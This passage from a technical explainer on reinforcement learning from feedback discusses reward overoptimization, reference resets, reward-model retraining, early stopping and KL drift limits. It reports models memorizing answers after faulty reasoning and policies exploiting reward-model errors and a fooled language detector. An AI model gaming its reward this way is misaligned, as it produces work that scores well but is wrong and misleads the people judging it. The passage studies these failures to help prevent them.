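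Checkable and proxy rewards are not cleanly separate, though, because a program with a definite output can still reward the wrong behavior. Xiong and colleagues found that their models sometimes memorized a final answer and gave it after incorrect reasoning. They therefore discarded solutions in which the model ignored an error message from its own code and still produced the correct answer. In the multilingual work, an automatic detector rated a response as more than 99.999% Thai even though the response contained a lot of English and Chinese.

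Small errors also matter more after many resets. If each of a checker's rewards is off by at most ε, N exact rounds can shift any response's log-probability by at most 2Nε/β from its value under accurate rewards. For ε = 0.02 and β = 0.5, this limit is 0.08 nats after one round, or about 8% in probability, and 1.6 nats after 20 rounds, or about a factor of five. A checker that is accurate enough for a few rounds can therefore still be unsafe to maximize.

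Even an accurate checker measures only the task it covers. Xiong and colleagues tested their models only on mathematics, so their comparison supports resets for that task but doesn't show how resets affect the model's other skills.

### Keeping a proxy from taking over

Retraining the reward model addresses the objection about proxies most directly, because new labels can correct the errors that the latest policy exploits. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, retraining worked best when each new reward model was trained on all the preference data collected so far. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. After retraining, it stayed positive at similar distances. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. But the most reliable version restarted every round from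 the supervised model, so it avoided the accumulated drift that reference resets cause. Retraining alone did not make it safe to continue from a policy that had already learned undesirable behavior.

Developers can also stop after a few rounds, but they can't use the training reward to decide when. In the experiment with the judge model, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Xiong and colleagues could choose a stopping point with 1,000 held-out mathematics prompts because final answers are easy to check. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, early stopping relied on comparisons by GPT-4.1 Nano. For tasks that only humans can judge, developers need more labels for each extra checkpoint they evaluate.

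Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the reward gradient, which steers training directly toward flat regions. This scored 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% on the three AlpacaFarm models, better than either kind of reference. With the judge model, it raised the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K to 67.8%. They warn that it could also favor a flat region where the reward is wrong. This happens in the four-response example if each response has its own adjustable score, because the gradient then vanishes at every greedy policy, including the one that always writes the bad text. The method therefore depends on whether reward-model errors fall in flat regions in practice, and it does not limit how far the policy can move from π_0.

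KL from the original model measures total drift, which KL from a moving reference hides. Both groups of researchers plotted gold scores against this divergence, and their results show why it is hard to choose a single limit. For Wolf and colleagues' first reward model, a limit below 200 nats would have prevented the collapse, but the same limit would have been stricter than necessary for the retrained reward models. In the summarization experiment, the gold score at a given divergence also depended on how training had reached it. A sudden rise in total drift is a good reason to inspect the model's outputs, but the amount of drift alone doesn't show whether they have improved.
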